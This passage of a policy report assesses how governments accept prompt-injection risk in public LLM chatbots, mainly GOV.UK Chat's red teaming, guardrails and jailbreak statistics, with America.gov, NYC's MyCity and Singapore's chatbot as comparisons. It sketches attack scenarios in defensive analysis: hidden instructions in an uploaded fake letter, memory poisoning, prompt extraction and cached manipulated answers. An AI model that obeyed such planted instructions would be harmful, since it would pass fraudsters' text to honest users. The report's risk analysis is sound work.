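| NCSC-IE's guidelines | No | They rely on a companion risk assessment for the threats | No, but the body sets its own criteria before testing | The public body, with a named accountable owner |
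| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies | No | No | An official, in the impact assessment for a high-impact use |
| NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* | No | No; NIST covers it in other documents | No | The organisation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 15 and 50 | Yes | No | Only that the remaining risk of a high-risk system is "acceptable" | The provider of a high-risk system |

### Should governments set a limit?

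The best reason not to set a national limit on the attack success rate is that the same rate can mean a few off-topic poems for one operator and a stolen database for another. Any single limit would either stop harmless services or be dangerously loose for services where an attack could expose a database.

A numerical limit would also be hard to enforce, because operators could choose weak attacks for their tests. Suppose a government allowed no more than one successful attack in 1,000 attempts. To show compliance with 95% confidence, an operator would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes. If it used weak attacks to get that result, readers could not tell from the final figure. The limit would also become outdated as models improved, perhaps before consultation on it had finished.

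A rule that permits a risk when it is "acceptable" is nearly circular. An auditor can check whether a council held a meeting and kept a record, but can't show that its decision was wrong. Two councils could buy the same chatbot, run the same tests and make opposite decisions while both following the rule.

The organisation setting the limit also has an interest in the outcome. A council saves money when residents use the chatbot instead of the phone, while part of the harm from a leak falls on people who had no part in the decision. Small public bodies may also have no one who can question a supplier's test results. "Corporate risk tolerance" is a reasonable standard for a company risking its own money, but it is poorly suited to a public body risking other people's medical or financial records.

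The arguments against a limit are strong for limits on attack success rates but much weaker for limits on what a chatbot can reach. A government could forbid public chatbots from retrieving any record unless ordinary code has already confirmed that the visitor may see it, and an auditor could check this without counting attacks. The playbook's rule on irreversible actions already sets this type of limit, although its wording needs improvement. Some cases would be awkward, such as a daughter who manages her father's care, but the code can check whether he has authorised her.

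Operators would still judge the less serious risks, including the limericks and most wrong answers, where local circumstances matter and mistakes are easier to correct. For these risks, governments could make Ireland's questions compulsory. The council would then have to write down its limit before testing, name the person who accepted the result, and publish both.

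## How the UK government weighed the risk for GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is an LLM chatbot that uses the guidance on GOV.UK, the UK government's main website, to answer questions about tax, benefits, driving and other government matters. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of DSIT that runs the site, built the chatbot. GDS knew from its own tests that people could manipulate the chatbot when it made the tool available to everyone who uses the GOV.UK app in 2026. GDS doesn't appear to have published a single document explaining this decision, but its blog posts, technical notes and transparency record give most of the reasoning.

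### The prototype

GDS built the first version in July 2023, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026). It tested the chatbot in five phases, described in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The first three phases were internal and included a red teaming exercise in which colleagues from across government tried to make the chatbot misbehave. Matthew Gregory, the lead data scientist, told a reader in the comments that the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had been "quite robust" against this, and that the team had added safeguards against the exploits it found. A dozen users tried the chatbot in the fourth phase, and GDS invited 1,000 to the fifth.

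Of the 157 people whose survey answers GDS analysed, nearly 70% found the chatbot's responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The responses weren't accurate enough for GOV.UK, and a few contained invented facts, mostly when the questions were ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users also dismissed the warnings about errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. GDS treated this as an accuracy problem, but it matters for manipulation too, because a false answer that someone has manipulated the chatbot into giving also appears under the GOV.UK name.

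### What GDS accepted in 2024

In February 2024 GDS decided to develop the chatbot for a public pilot (*Pilot Technical Architecture*, 2024). Further red teaming then exposed problems that the developers didn't think they could fix by rewording the prompt, so in July they decided to add a check on the model's answers (*Output guardrails*, Government Digital Service, 2024).

The GOV.UK Chat team considered three designs. A separate LLM call for each rule would have been flexible and transparent, but slow and expensive. A single call covering every rule would have been cheaper and faster, but its long prompt was more likely to go wrong. Training a model specially for the job would have required a large set of examples and later retraining. The team chose the single call, using GPT-4o, because it had done well in tests and they had a pilot deadline to meet.

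The developers planned to pay particular attention to false refusals, which would get in the way of honest users. They also recognised that the check would sometimes let an inappropriate answer through, and called this "acceptable in a closed pilot". GDS does not accept a specific failure so plainly anywhere else in the published papers, and its acceptance here depended on the pilot being closed.

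The pilot began in November 2024. Up to 15,000 business users could take part through links on 30 GOV.UK pages, according to the UK government's press release *Government’s experimental AI chatbot to help people set up small businesses*. In it, the government admitted that it "cannot predict and fully control every response". In *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), GDS accepted that no system can be completely secure against people trying to generate harmful answers.

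In a separate post about jailbreaking, *GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024), GDS gave its reasons for going ahead. Its testers had already got the chatbot to misbehave, and GDS acknowledged that jailbreaking "remains a possibility". But it argued that only people who try to get harmful output will see it, so someone asking an ordinary question about VAT need not worry. It also argued that testing with real users was the best way to develop the technology, because this would reveal weaknesses that the team could then fix.

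Two months later the team had to decide how much of its code to publish. Under the government's service standard, new source code should be open. But the jailbreak tests had shown that an attacker who had the prompts gained "a significant advantage". The prompts also contained inflammatory examples of what the chatbot should not do, which could have embarrassed GDS. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes the compromise of publishing the program's logic but keeping the prompts private. Keeping them private probably makes attacks harder for a while, but users can often extract a prompt from the chatbot itself, so GDS can't rely on the prompts staying secret.

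### Which harms the design removes

By October 2025, the chatbot ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and GDS was ready to test it in the GOV.UK app. The transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, describes the system for that test. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developer documentation updated in April 2026, adds detail about the checks.

When a user sends a question, ordinary code first checks it for common patterns of personal data, such as an email address or a 16-digit card number. If it finds one, it rejects the message and tells the user why. An LLM call then checks whether the question is a jailbreak attempt and returns a pass or a fail. Another LLM call sorts questions by type, so that greetings and requests for personal advice are handled differently from questions about the rules.

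For a question that the guidance can answer, the software searches about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages. Claude writes an answer from the most relevant passages. Another LLM call checks the answer against a numbered list of rules prohibiting things like personal data, illegal advice and political rhetoric, and returns the numbers of any rules it breaks. If the answer passes, the user receives it with links to the source pages.

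| Design choice | Harm it removes or reduces | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| The search covers only published pages | Users can't extract unpublished documents | Misleading answers, and text from the model's general knowledge |
| GDS leaves out types of document likely to hold personal data | The chatbot is much less likely to repeat somebody's details | Details in documents that the filter misses, which are already public |
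| Code rejects messages with common personal data | Fewer details reach the model and the stored logs | Names, illnesses and anything else without a fixed pattern |
| The chatbot takes no decisions or actions | Users can't make it change a record, send an email or pay anyone | Somebody may act on a wrong answer |
| An LLM checks each question | Many attacks fail before the model writes anything | Attacks that also deceive the checker |
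| An LLM checks each answer | Fewer offensive or out-of-scope answers reach the user | Bad answers that the checker misses |
| Every answer comes with links | Honest users can catch mistakes | Users who don't follow the links, and cropped screenshots |

The limits on documents and actions do the most to contain an attack, because they stay in force no matter what the user types. The two LLM checks only make an attack less likely to work.

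In March 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords, said that Chat's answers come exclusively from guidance on GOV.UK. The search supplies only that guidance, but the model also has everything it learned in training. According to GDS's record, the system instructs the model to ignore that knowledge. A successful attack overrides such instructions, so a user could still get a rude poem or a political opinion under the government's name, though neither would contain anything secret.

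GDS tells users not to enter personal data, but some of them will. Staff had to edit several reader comments on the blog post *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (Government Digital Service, 2025) because they contained personal details. GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months, and authorised members of its AI team can read them. The chatbot's search doesn't cover these stored conversations, so prompt injection wouldn't expose them, but an ordinary database breach could.

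Storing conversations centrally probably also improves security. The software reads each question from GDS's database before answering it. If it reads the earlier messages from there too, a user can't forge the chatbot's previous replies. Visitors could do this with the website plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied.

### What the testers concluded

Before the October test, the AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed how well the chatbot resisted jailbreaking. GDS also had the system's security tested in an IT health check, which covered the same risk. GDS says both groups of testers found the chatbot resilient overall and warned that nobody can guarantee every jailbreaking attempt will fail.

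This summary doesn't include the number of attempts or successes, or a description of what any successful attacks produced, all of which a risk owner would want to know. A tester could reasonably call a system resilient after getting past it once in 1,000 attempts or once in 50. GDS may have these figures and may have shown them to the person who accepted the risk. The record names the Director of Products and Services as the senior responsible owner, which is more than many of the official documents in the previous section require, but it doesn't include how much risk the director was prepared to accept.

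AISI has as much relevant expertise as anyone in government. But AISI and GDS are both part of DSIT, so AISI's assessment wasn't entirely independent. Anthropic helped with the guardrails and the red teaming, and it also supplies the model.

For the October test, GDS allowed for up to 2,000 users over four weeks, after which it would withdraw access. GDS reported in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that 641 people asked 2,670 questions. In the earlier web pilot, 10,136 people had asked 23,838. Across both, GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts and said the guardrails had prevented every one.

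If each attempt was a single question, about 1.9% of all questions were attacks, or one in 52. Most operators have no measured figure for this share and can only guess. The 1.9% is about ten times the share assumed in the earlier council chatbot example, although that example counted conversations rather than questions.

None of the 508 attacks succeeded, but if the attempts were independent, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%. The figure also combines two systems. Nine in ten of the questions went to the web version, which began its pilot on OpenAI's models. If attacks made up the same share of questions in both versions, the app received only about 51 of them, and its true success rate could be as high as nearly 6% by the same calculation.

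The count of attempts may also be unreliable, because GDS doesn't explain how it identified them. If it counted only the messages that its guardrail blocked, the guardrail would have had a perfect record by definition, because any attack it missed would have gone uncounted. Staff and automated monitoring might have caught such an attack afterwards, but in the web pilot people scored only 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, fewer than one in 20.

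The transparency record defines a jailbreak as getting any output outside the chatbot's intended use, while the report on the pilots defines it as tricking the system into an "inappropriate or harmful response". A user who got a harmless poem would have succeeded under the first definition but perhaps not under the second.

The 508 failed attempts by members of the public are still reassuring about casual attackers, since GDS noticed no successes. They are weaker evidence about skilled, patient attackers, because red teamers did get through in 2024 and GDS hasn't published how often testers have succeeded since it strengthened the guardrails.

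### Opening it to everyone

GDS announced in March 2026 that the pilots had given it the confidence to widen access. On 26 March it switched Chat on for users of the GOV.UK app without publicity, to see how people used it and whether the safety measures worked. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026). AISI had helped with safety checks before the release. The day after the launch, GDS's data scientists wrote that their two layers of guardrails greatly reduced the risks, but that no LLM application is "completely foolproof".

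Users have to sign in with a GOV.UK One Login account, then opt in to Chat and agree to its terms and conditions, *GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2025). The terms warn that answers may in exceptional cases be "unreliable or offensive" and make users responsible for checking them. The UK government's launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised "clear, reliable answers instantly". GDS had known since 2023 that some people discount warnings on anything with the GOV.UK name, and the press release will not have encouraged them to take the warnings more seriously.

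The app itself gives users more warning. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026), published in August, describes three introductory screens that explain what Chat covers, that it can make mistakes, and how GDS uses the conversations. GDS still called Chat experimental then, as it does on the page *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025).

There seem to have been no news reports of anyone manipulating Chat since its release. This is mildly encouraging, because somebody has probably tried: at the rate seen in the pilots, the first 15,000 questions would have included nearly 300 attempts. Users who have signed in with a government account may also be less inclined to attack the chatbot or to post the results.

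### What users gain

GDS's evidence that people like Chat is fairly consistent, but some of it comes from few responses. GDS analysed 45 responses to the survey after the app test, in which 73% found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. If all 45 people answered the question about usefulness, the true figure could be from about 59% to 84%, so the survey is too small to show an improvement on the 70% who found it useful in 2023. Satisfaction hadn't risen, even though accuracy had gone from 76% in GDS's earliest benchmark to 90%.

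How Chat compares with other ways of finding the same information matters more. Two readers asked about this in 2024, and Gregory replied that GDS had made no direct comparison because its measures of search satisfaction weren't suitable. The web pilot provided some evidence, from 99 remote usability tests with five timed tasks each, a diary study and interviews. GDS concluded in the transparency record that Chat was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK alone, and "comparable" to GOV.UK Search.

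The government gave the public an LLM with a flaw that nobody can fully fix. On this evidence, the chatbot was about as fast and easy to use as the search box people already had, which makes the benefit sound small.

But Chat, unlike search, can combine pages from several departments, so that a new parent who asks what help is available gets one answer instead of a list of links. Users told GDS that this made it a better starting point for exploring a subject, and some said it had saved them a phone call. An average over timed tasks could easily hide a large benefit on complicated questions and a small loss on simple ones, especially as Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer in the app test.

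Without Chat, some people would use other AI tools rather than GOV.UK Search. GDS cites Ofcom figures showing that 54% of adults use AI tools and that three-quarters of online adults at least sometimes read the AI summaries on search pages. GDS says that Chat scores higher than widely used AI assistants on questions about government, but it gives no figures for those assistants. Chat is probably an improvement for people who would otherwise have asked one of them.

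The claim about phone calls is the least certain. Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and the launch announcement cites research suggesting that Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. But many of those callers phoned even though they could have found the answer through search. Chat handled about 300 questions a day in its first seven weeks. Although this was before any publicity, the saving was still a forecast when the government launched Chat.

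### Does the reasoning hold up?

GDS's main argument is that bad output reaches only the people who try for it, which is mostly right for this design. The chatbot has no private records to reveal and can't do anything to anyone's account. If someone forces it to write an insult, they are the only person insulted, and the government is slightly embarrassed.

The exceptions described earlier still apply. Somebody could post a cropped screenshot of a false visa deadline, which readers might believe because they trust GOV.UK, or a fraudster could persuade people to paste in text that produces false instructions. Both seem less effective than building a fake government website, which criminals already do, so they are weak reasons for withholding Chat. But GDS shouldn't tell people that not asking for bad output is their only protection against it.

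GDS had a good argument for testing the pilot in the open. For example, it found that the chatbot failed to answer some badly phrased questions, and changed it to ask the user to clarify. Open testing is less useful for learning about attacks, because a team learns only from those it notices, and malicious users, unlike hired testers, may not report their successes. The value of testing also can't by itself justify a permanent public service, so by 2026 GDS needed to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable for a service open to everyone.

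GDS may have argued internally that the remaining risk was acceptable for a public launch, but the published papers don't contain that argument. The July 2024 risk acceptance covered a closed pilot, and the October 2025 transparency record covered a four-week test with a maximum of 2,000 users. The 2026 announcements report good results but don't give a limit on successful attacks that GDS had set beforehand, so an outsider can't tell whether GDS would have delayed the launch if one in 100 test attacks had succeeded.

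GDS has a fair reason to keep its prompts and the details of successful attacks private. That reason doesn't apply to the number of attempts and successes, because an attacker would learn very little from it. OpenAI publishes success rates for attacks on its own models.

Despite these gaps, the decision looks defensible. Suppose Chat receives a million questions a year and 1.9% of them are attacks, as in the pilots. At the upper limit of 0.6% for the success rate, about 110 attacks would succeed. At the invented £20 per piece of nonsense used earlier, they would cost about £2,300 in total, or a quarter of a penny per question. Even a 6% success rate would cost only a little over 2p per question. GOV.UK has more reputation to lose than a council, and one memorable screenshot could cost far more than £20 in staff time. But even a modest advantage over search would probably cover the cost of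 prompt injection.

It is less clear that the advantage outweighs the chatbot's ordinary mistakes. On the same assumptions, 90% accuracy means that about 100,000 answers in every million fall short of GDS's standard, while at most about 1,200 attacks succeed. GDS marks strictly, and many of the inaccurate answers are only incomplete. But honest users receive them, and they wouldn't get such answers from a search box that only lists official pages. The case that GDS launched too early is therefore stronger on accuracy than on jailbreaking.

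### If Chat starts to act

Even without new powers, some of GDS's plans would change the risk. GDS said in March that later in 2026 it would start testing ways to offer Chat on the GOV.UK website. The site has over 11 million users a week, who don't have to sign in to read it. If they could also use Chat there without an account, attackers would be anonymous. GDS is also considering showing each answer as the model writes it. Users liked this in tests, but GDS currently checks each answer before the user sees any of it, so it would have to redesign some of its guardrails.

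The larger change would be to let Chat carry out tasks. In its December 2025 vision for the service, GDS said it was exploring "simple transactions" with government, inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI, and ways to hand users over to a department's own staff or AI agent. GDS was still experimenting with agents in May 2026.

If Chat could change the address on a driving licence, an attack could affect a driver who had never opened the app. It would then no longer be enough to argue that bad output reaches only people who ask for it. GDS could limit the risk with the ownership check, confirmation and notice described earlier, using One Login to establish who the user is. It would also have to decide whether the user's own confirmation meets the AI Playbook's requirement for human review.

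Handing a request from Chat to a department's agent creates a different weakness. The agent would receive text that the user had influenced, but from a government system that it had reason to trust. If it gave that text more authority than a message typed by a stranger, an attacker could use Chat to get requests past checks that would have stopped them if sent directly to the department. The agent should have only the access that the user has, whichever system passes on the request.

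In a separate project that is already further in this direction, Anthropic is helping DSIT build an assistant for GOV.UK. It will give job seekers personal career advice, direct them to suitable services and remember their circumstances between visits. Users will be able to control what it remembers. Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* reported that the service would be optional and that the pilot should begin later in 2026.

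GOV.UK Chat refuses requests for advice and asks people not to enter personal details. The new assistant has to give advice and use those details to be useful. Someone might tell it about an illness or a criminal conviction that explains a gap in their employment, and it would still have that information the next time they signed in. If the assistant saved a fraudster's text to its memory, that text could influence its advice weeks later. If the chat window displayed outside links or images, the fraudster could use them to obtain the stored details. GDS's published evidence about Chat doesn't cover any of these risks. The 508 failed attacks were on a chatbot with nothing private to reveal, so they are a poor guide to how hard people will try to attack one that stores personal details.

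## What happened with other government chatbots

Other governments' chatbots have had more visible problems than GOV.UK Chat, but most of the documented ones began with ordinary questions. Accurate answers from America.gov, the US federal government's chatbot, embarrassed the White House. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners they could do things the law forbids. Singapore's chatbot was still in beta testing in August 2026, so there is much less evidence to judge it by.

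### What America.gov can reach

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 and signed an executive order to set it up. The General Services Administration (GSA), an agency that supports the rest of the federal government, runs the site. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the site answers questions using about 29,000 government websites and links to the official pages behind each answer. It uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok models.

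At launch, the America.gov chatbot could explain an application but couldn't submit one. The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026) reported that it also couldn't process forms or handle renewals. Someone who manipulated it could therefore make it produce false or silly text on a .gov site, much as with GOV.UK Chat, but couldn't use it to change anyone's benefits.

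Users can also upload a PDF they received from the federal government and ask questions about it. This creates a risk that a chatbot limited to published pages doesn't have. For example, a fraudster could email a pensioner a fake Social Security letter containing hidden instructions for the chatbot. If the pensioner uploaded the letter to find out what it meant, the chatbot could reply with the fraudster's phone number. This would be indirect injection, and the victim would be an honest user. GSA could reduce the risk with ordinary code that removes any phone number or link not found on an official site.

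*Trump's New America.gov Chatbot Seems to Drop Acid* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the executive order requires the technology behind the site to be "accurate, reliable, and transparent". "Reliable" could include resistance to manipulation, but the phrase doesn't specify how much manipulation GSA should tolerate. The order's ban on creating "a centralized Federal system of records" on Americans is more useful for containing an attack, because it rules out one giant database. The ban doesn't by itself stop a chatbot from reaching many separate databases, though, and the order also requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site, according to *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026).

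That integration will change the risk. The next version, due in early 2027, will let users complete forms, applications and renewals, including enrolment in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Users will sign in through Login.gov, the government's shared account system. GSA will then need the ownership checks described earlier, which a chatbot that only answers from public pages does not need.

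### A planted poem and some plain questions

The strangest output at launch was almost certainly an Easter egg, a joke that the site's makers had hidden on purpose, though it looked like a successful attack. Users who typed "play minecraft" got a long, dreamlike text based on the poem at the end of the video game Minecraft, with "player" changed to "constituent". Pearl asked several users to try it, and all of them got the same text word for word. Language models usually vary their wording, so Pearl concluded that this was an Easter egg. The White House did not immediately answer Pearl's questions about it.

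*US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist* (Dent, 2026) reports that the chatbot then denied having produced the poem. Ordinary code may have returned the poem without adding it to the conversation that the model receives, in which case the model would have had no record of it. Whatever the reason for the denial, a screenshot of the poem would have looked just like proof of a successful injection, so anyone who counts attacks from screenshots on social media will get cases like this wrong.

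Reporters also got the political answers without trickery, by asking short factual questions that the chatbot answered from official sources. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, gives several examples. The chatbot said that official sources did not show widespread fraud changing the result of the 2020 election, that the constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that recent warming comes largely from human emissions. Trump has said or suggested otherwise on all three.

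Democratic politicians shared the answers, and one senator posted a screenshot of the chatbot stating that Joe Biden won in 2020. The operator suffered some of the same embarrassment as DPD did over its chatbot's rude poem, but this time because the chatbot had answered accurately. Embarrassment is therefore a poor measure of how badly a public chatbot has failed. A risk owner who scored incidents by bad headlines would rate these answers as worse than a wrong one that cost somebody money but never reached a newspaper.

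### Why did the answers change?

The refusals began while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election again, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felony charges. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes a similar change the next day. The chatbot had directly answered a question about voter fraud on 29 September but refused to answer it on 30 September. It still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

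The change was partial and temporary. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer Lotz at about 9:15 on the morning of 30 September, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. Another colleague, in Florida, got different responses to "Who won the 2020 election?" and to a question about what federal sources say about it. By the time the article came out that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those of the first day.

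An instruction to avoid politics would explain the sudden refusals, but it would not by itself explain why people in different places got different answers on the same day. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, suggested to Lotz that these questions may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so it answers or refuses partly by chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle them differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation agreed that chance could be the cause, but said the guardrails might also be aligning answers with what the president or his party wants.

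The White House said the site "will continue to be updated", which is consistent with all of these explanations, and GSA did not immediately respond to questions about its guardrails.

The stored answers also make it harder for outsiders to investigate. If 20 people ask the same question within an hour, they may all receive the same stored answer, which would provide little more evidence than a single result. GSA could clear up most of the doubt by publishing the date and purpose of each change to the system prompt, which would reveal much less to an attacker than the prompt itself.

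Storing answers could create a security problem too. Suppose a visitor manipulates the chatbot in one message and then asks a common question in the next. If the software stored the reply under that question alone, the next person to ask it would get the manipulated answer. GSA can prevent this by storing answers only to the first message in a conversation. Nothing indicates that GSA has made this mistake, but operators need to check for it if they argue that bad output reaches only the people who ask for it.

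The episode also shows a problem with how operators count attacks. If an operator forbids questions about elections, a visitor who rewords one to get past the refusal is carrying out a direct prompt injection, even if they only want an official fact. The operator's attack success rate falls when the chatbot withholds that fact more consistently. This hardly matters when a parcel company forbids poems, but a government chatbot's low attack success rate is reassuring only if the public also knows which subjects it is instructed to avoid.

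### MyCity's wrong answers

New York City released its chatbot in October 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams, to help people run a business in the city. It used Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its own web pages. From the start, a note on the site warned that the chatbot might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content".

In March 2024, The Markup and THE CITY published an investigation of New York City's chatbot, which reporters had tested with questions a business owner might ask. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, the chatbot said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances.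 The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

That same month Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, defended the chatbot at a panel discussion. Kim mentioned the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." Kim then added that the city could not lose that kind of trust "even one time", so he probably meant that such an error must not happen rather than that it was impossible. But no language model can meet a standard of zero errors, so this standard gave the city no way to decide when the chatbot's answers were good enough to launch it or bad enough to withdraw it.

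Adams kept the chatbot online and promised that the city would fix it and have "the best chatbot system on the globe". An adviser compared it to the early days of the map website MapQuest, which also made mistakes and then improved. The comparison was fairly sound as a prediction about language models in general, but it was a weak reason to keep giving out wrong legal information, because later improvements would not help a business owner who had already relied on a wrong answer.

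The city also rewrote the warning on the chatbot's page to call it "a beta product" and to tell users to check its answers against the links and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes, which could have led users who asked the same question to trust it more. A likely explanation is that the city had put the warning on the web page but not in the text that the model receives.

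The chatbot could also give different answers to the same question. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if a landlord doesn't make repairs, and the chatbot answered no. The reporters then asked twice in exactly the same words, and both answers were very different from the one the lawyer got. The city may have been changing the system at the time, but a chatbot's answers can also vary by chance, which makes errors easy to miss in testing. If a chatbot gets a question wrong 30% of the time, a tester who asks once has a 70% chance of missing the error. Asking five times cuts that to about 17%.

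City staff later improved some answers and seem to have limited the kinds of question the chatbot would take. But in March 2025, a year after the investigation, they extended the chatbot, still labelled "beta", from business matters to city services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published that December, found that it was still in beta testing after more than two years and still didn't give consistently accurate responses.

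Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor, announced early in 2026 that the city would close the MyCity chatbot, and it was offline by 4 February. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* quotes him calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at around half a million dollars. Building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the cost of maintaining it is unclear. The $100 million in the comptroller's audit is for the whole MyCity programme, which included a childcare portal. Mamdani acknowledged that closing the chatbot would not close the city's $12 billion budget gap.

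Mamdani gave cost and usefulness as his reasons and did not mention security. But usefulness also matters for security, because an operator accepts residual risk in return for some benefit. If a chatbot is unusable, even a very small risk of manipulation is too much.

### How injection compares with ordinary error

MyCity's record suggests that ordinary mistakes can be a much bigger problem than injection for a chatbot that only gives information. Some arithmetic shows why this is likely to be common. Let a be the share of questions that are attacks, s the share of attacks that succeed, and e the share of honest questions that get a wrong answer. Mistakes outnumber successful attacks whenever

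(1 − a)e > as.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of questions are attacks and 5% of those attacks succeed. Wrong answers to honest questions would then outnumber successful attacks unless the chatbot answered about 99.9% of honest questions correctly. Even if the operator had no defences and every attack succeeded, wrong answers would still be more common at any accuracy below about 98%. GOV.UK Chat scored 90% on its own strict measure.

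| In 100,000 questions, 2% of them attacks | Successful attacks | Wrong answers to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of attacks succeed, 90% accuracy | 100 | 9,800 |
| 5% of attacks succeed, 99% accuracy | 100 | 980 |
| All attacks succeed, 99% accuracy | 2,000 | 980 |

The two failures also harm different people. A visitor who gets an information chatbot to write a limerick knows the result is nonsense. But a restaurant owner who asks in good faith about tips may act on a wrong answer, and the waiters who lose money may never have heard of the chatbot.

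Injection may deserve more attention in the long run, because operators can reduce mistakes over time but nobody can fully remove injection. Better models and better retrieval should raise accuracy, and above about 99.9% in the first example, attacks would cause more bad answers than mistakes would. But attack success rates have been falling as well, and some mistakes will remain. The council doesn't always have to choose between the two, because the pre-written answers suggested earlier for high-stakes questions protect against both.

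The comparison reverses when a chatbot can reach private records. If each wrong answer cost an average of £5, an invented figure, it would take 500,000 of them to match the £2.5 million theft in the earlier council example. New York could have had this problem. Elsewhere on MyCity, people could save their Social Security numbers and upload documents for childcare applications, and the city originally planned to use such data to recommend benefits. A chatbot that made those recommendations would have needed access to some of that data, and counting its wrong answers would no longer have been enough to judge its risk.

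The reporters tested MyCity with questions that mattered and that they could check. This was a good way to find serious failures, but it can't provide an error rate for the formula. The MyCity case is also weak evidence that people rarely attack such chatbots, because anyone who wanted an embarrassing screenshot could get one by asking an ordinary question and had little reason to learn prompt injection.

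### Singapore's beta test

In August 2026 Singapore's government was testing a chatbot meant to make official information easier to find. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reported that the chatbot does not replace helplines or the officers who speak with the public, according to the two bodies responsible for it, GovTech (the government's technology agency) and the Public Service Division.

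This promise is more useful than a general warning about errors, if the government keeps it. People can check an odd answer with a human, and those who distrust chatbots can get help without using this one. A real choice was one of the conditions that make it easier to justify imposing a risk on the public. The promise doesn't make manipulation less likely, and it would be worth less if the government later cut helpline staff because the chatbot was handling most questions.

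Calling a chatbot a "beta" gives much weaker protection, as New York's experience shows. The label limits the risk only if it comes with an end date, a maximum number of users or a standard the chatbot must meet before it leaves testing. GDS, for example, capped its app test at 2,000 users and four weeks. To judge the remaining risk in Singapore, an outsider would need the kind of figures that GDS did not publish for GOV.UK Chat, including how many of the testers' attacks succeeded.

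### What three cases can support

| | America.gov | MyCity | Singapore's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Published federal information and users' uploaded PDFs; applications due in 2027 | City web pages, first on business and later on city services | Official information |
| What officials said about risk | The order requires accuracy, reliability and transparency; GSA gave no immediate answer about guardrails | A warning about errors from launch, while officials praised the chatbot as trustworthy | It does not replace helplines or officers |
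| Documented trouble | Accurate but embarrassing answers, then inconsistent refusals | Wrong legal information | Still in testing |
| Response | A promise of continuing updates | New warnings, some fixes, a wider scope, then closure | Still in testing |

New York was more open about its chatbot's errors than the federal government was about America.gov's guardrails, at least in that site's first days. But this openness did little good when the city's page warned people not to rely on the answers and its officials told people to trust them. America.gov's answers changed within hours of embarrassing the president, although nobody outside the government can say whether the change was deliberate. New York's MyCity chatbot, by contrast, stayed online for almost two years after reporters showed that it was misinforming people about workers' and tenants' rights.

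Two cases can't establish that governments react faster to embarrassment than to harm, and these two differ in too many other ways. One operator is a city and the other a national government, and their models are about three years apart. The gap between the models, rather than America.gov's design, could also explain why its answers were more accurate.

The cases are an even worse guide to how often attacks succeed. Operators themselves may not know whether anyone has successfully attacked their chatbots. Even if nobody had successfully attacked any of these three, and they were a random sample of government chatbots, up to 63% of government chatbots could still have been successfully attacked, at 95% confidence. The three are not a random sample, because two of them are well known only after journalists found something wrong. Chatbots that work, or that leak unnoticed, get much less coverage.

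The MyCity case alone shows that a government chatbot can mislead people about the law for a long time without anyone attacking it, so passing a security test is not a sufficient reason to launch. The three cases do not show that injection is a minor risk for government chatbots in general, because the documented failures all involved chatbots that gave information but took no actions. If America.gov starts handling Medicare enrolments in 2027, an attacker will have much more to gain from it than an embarrassing screenshot.
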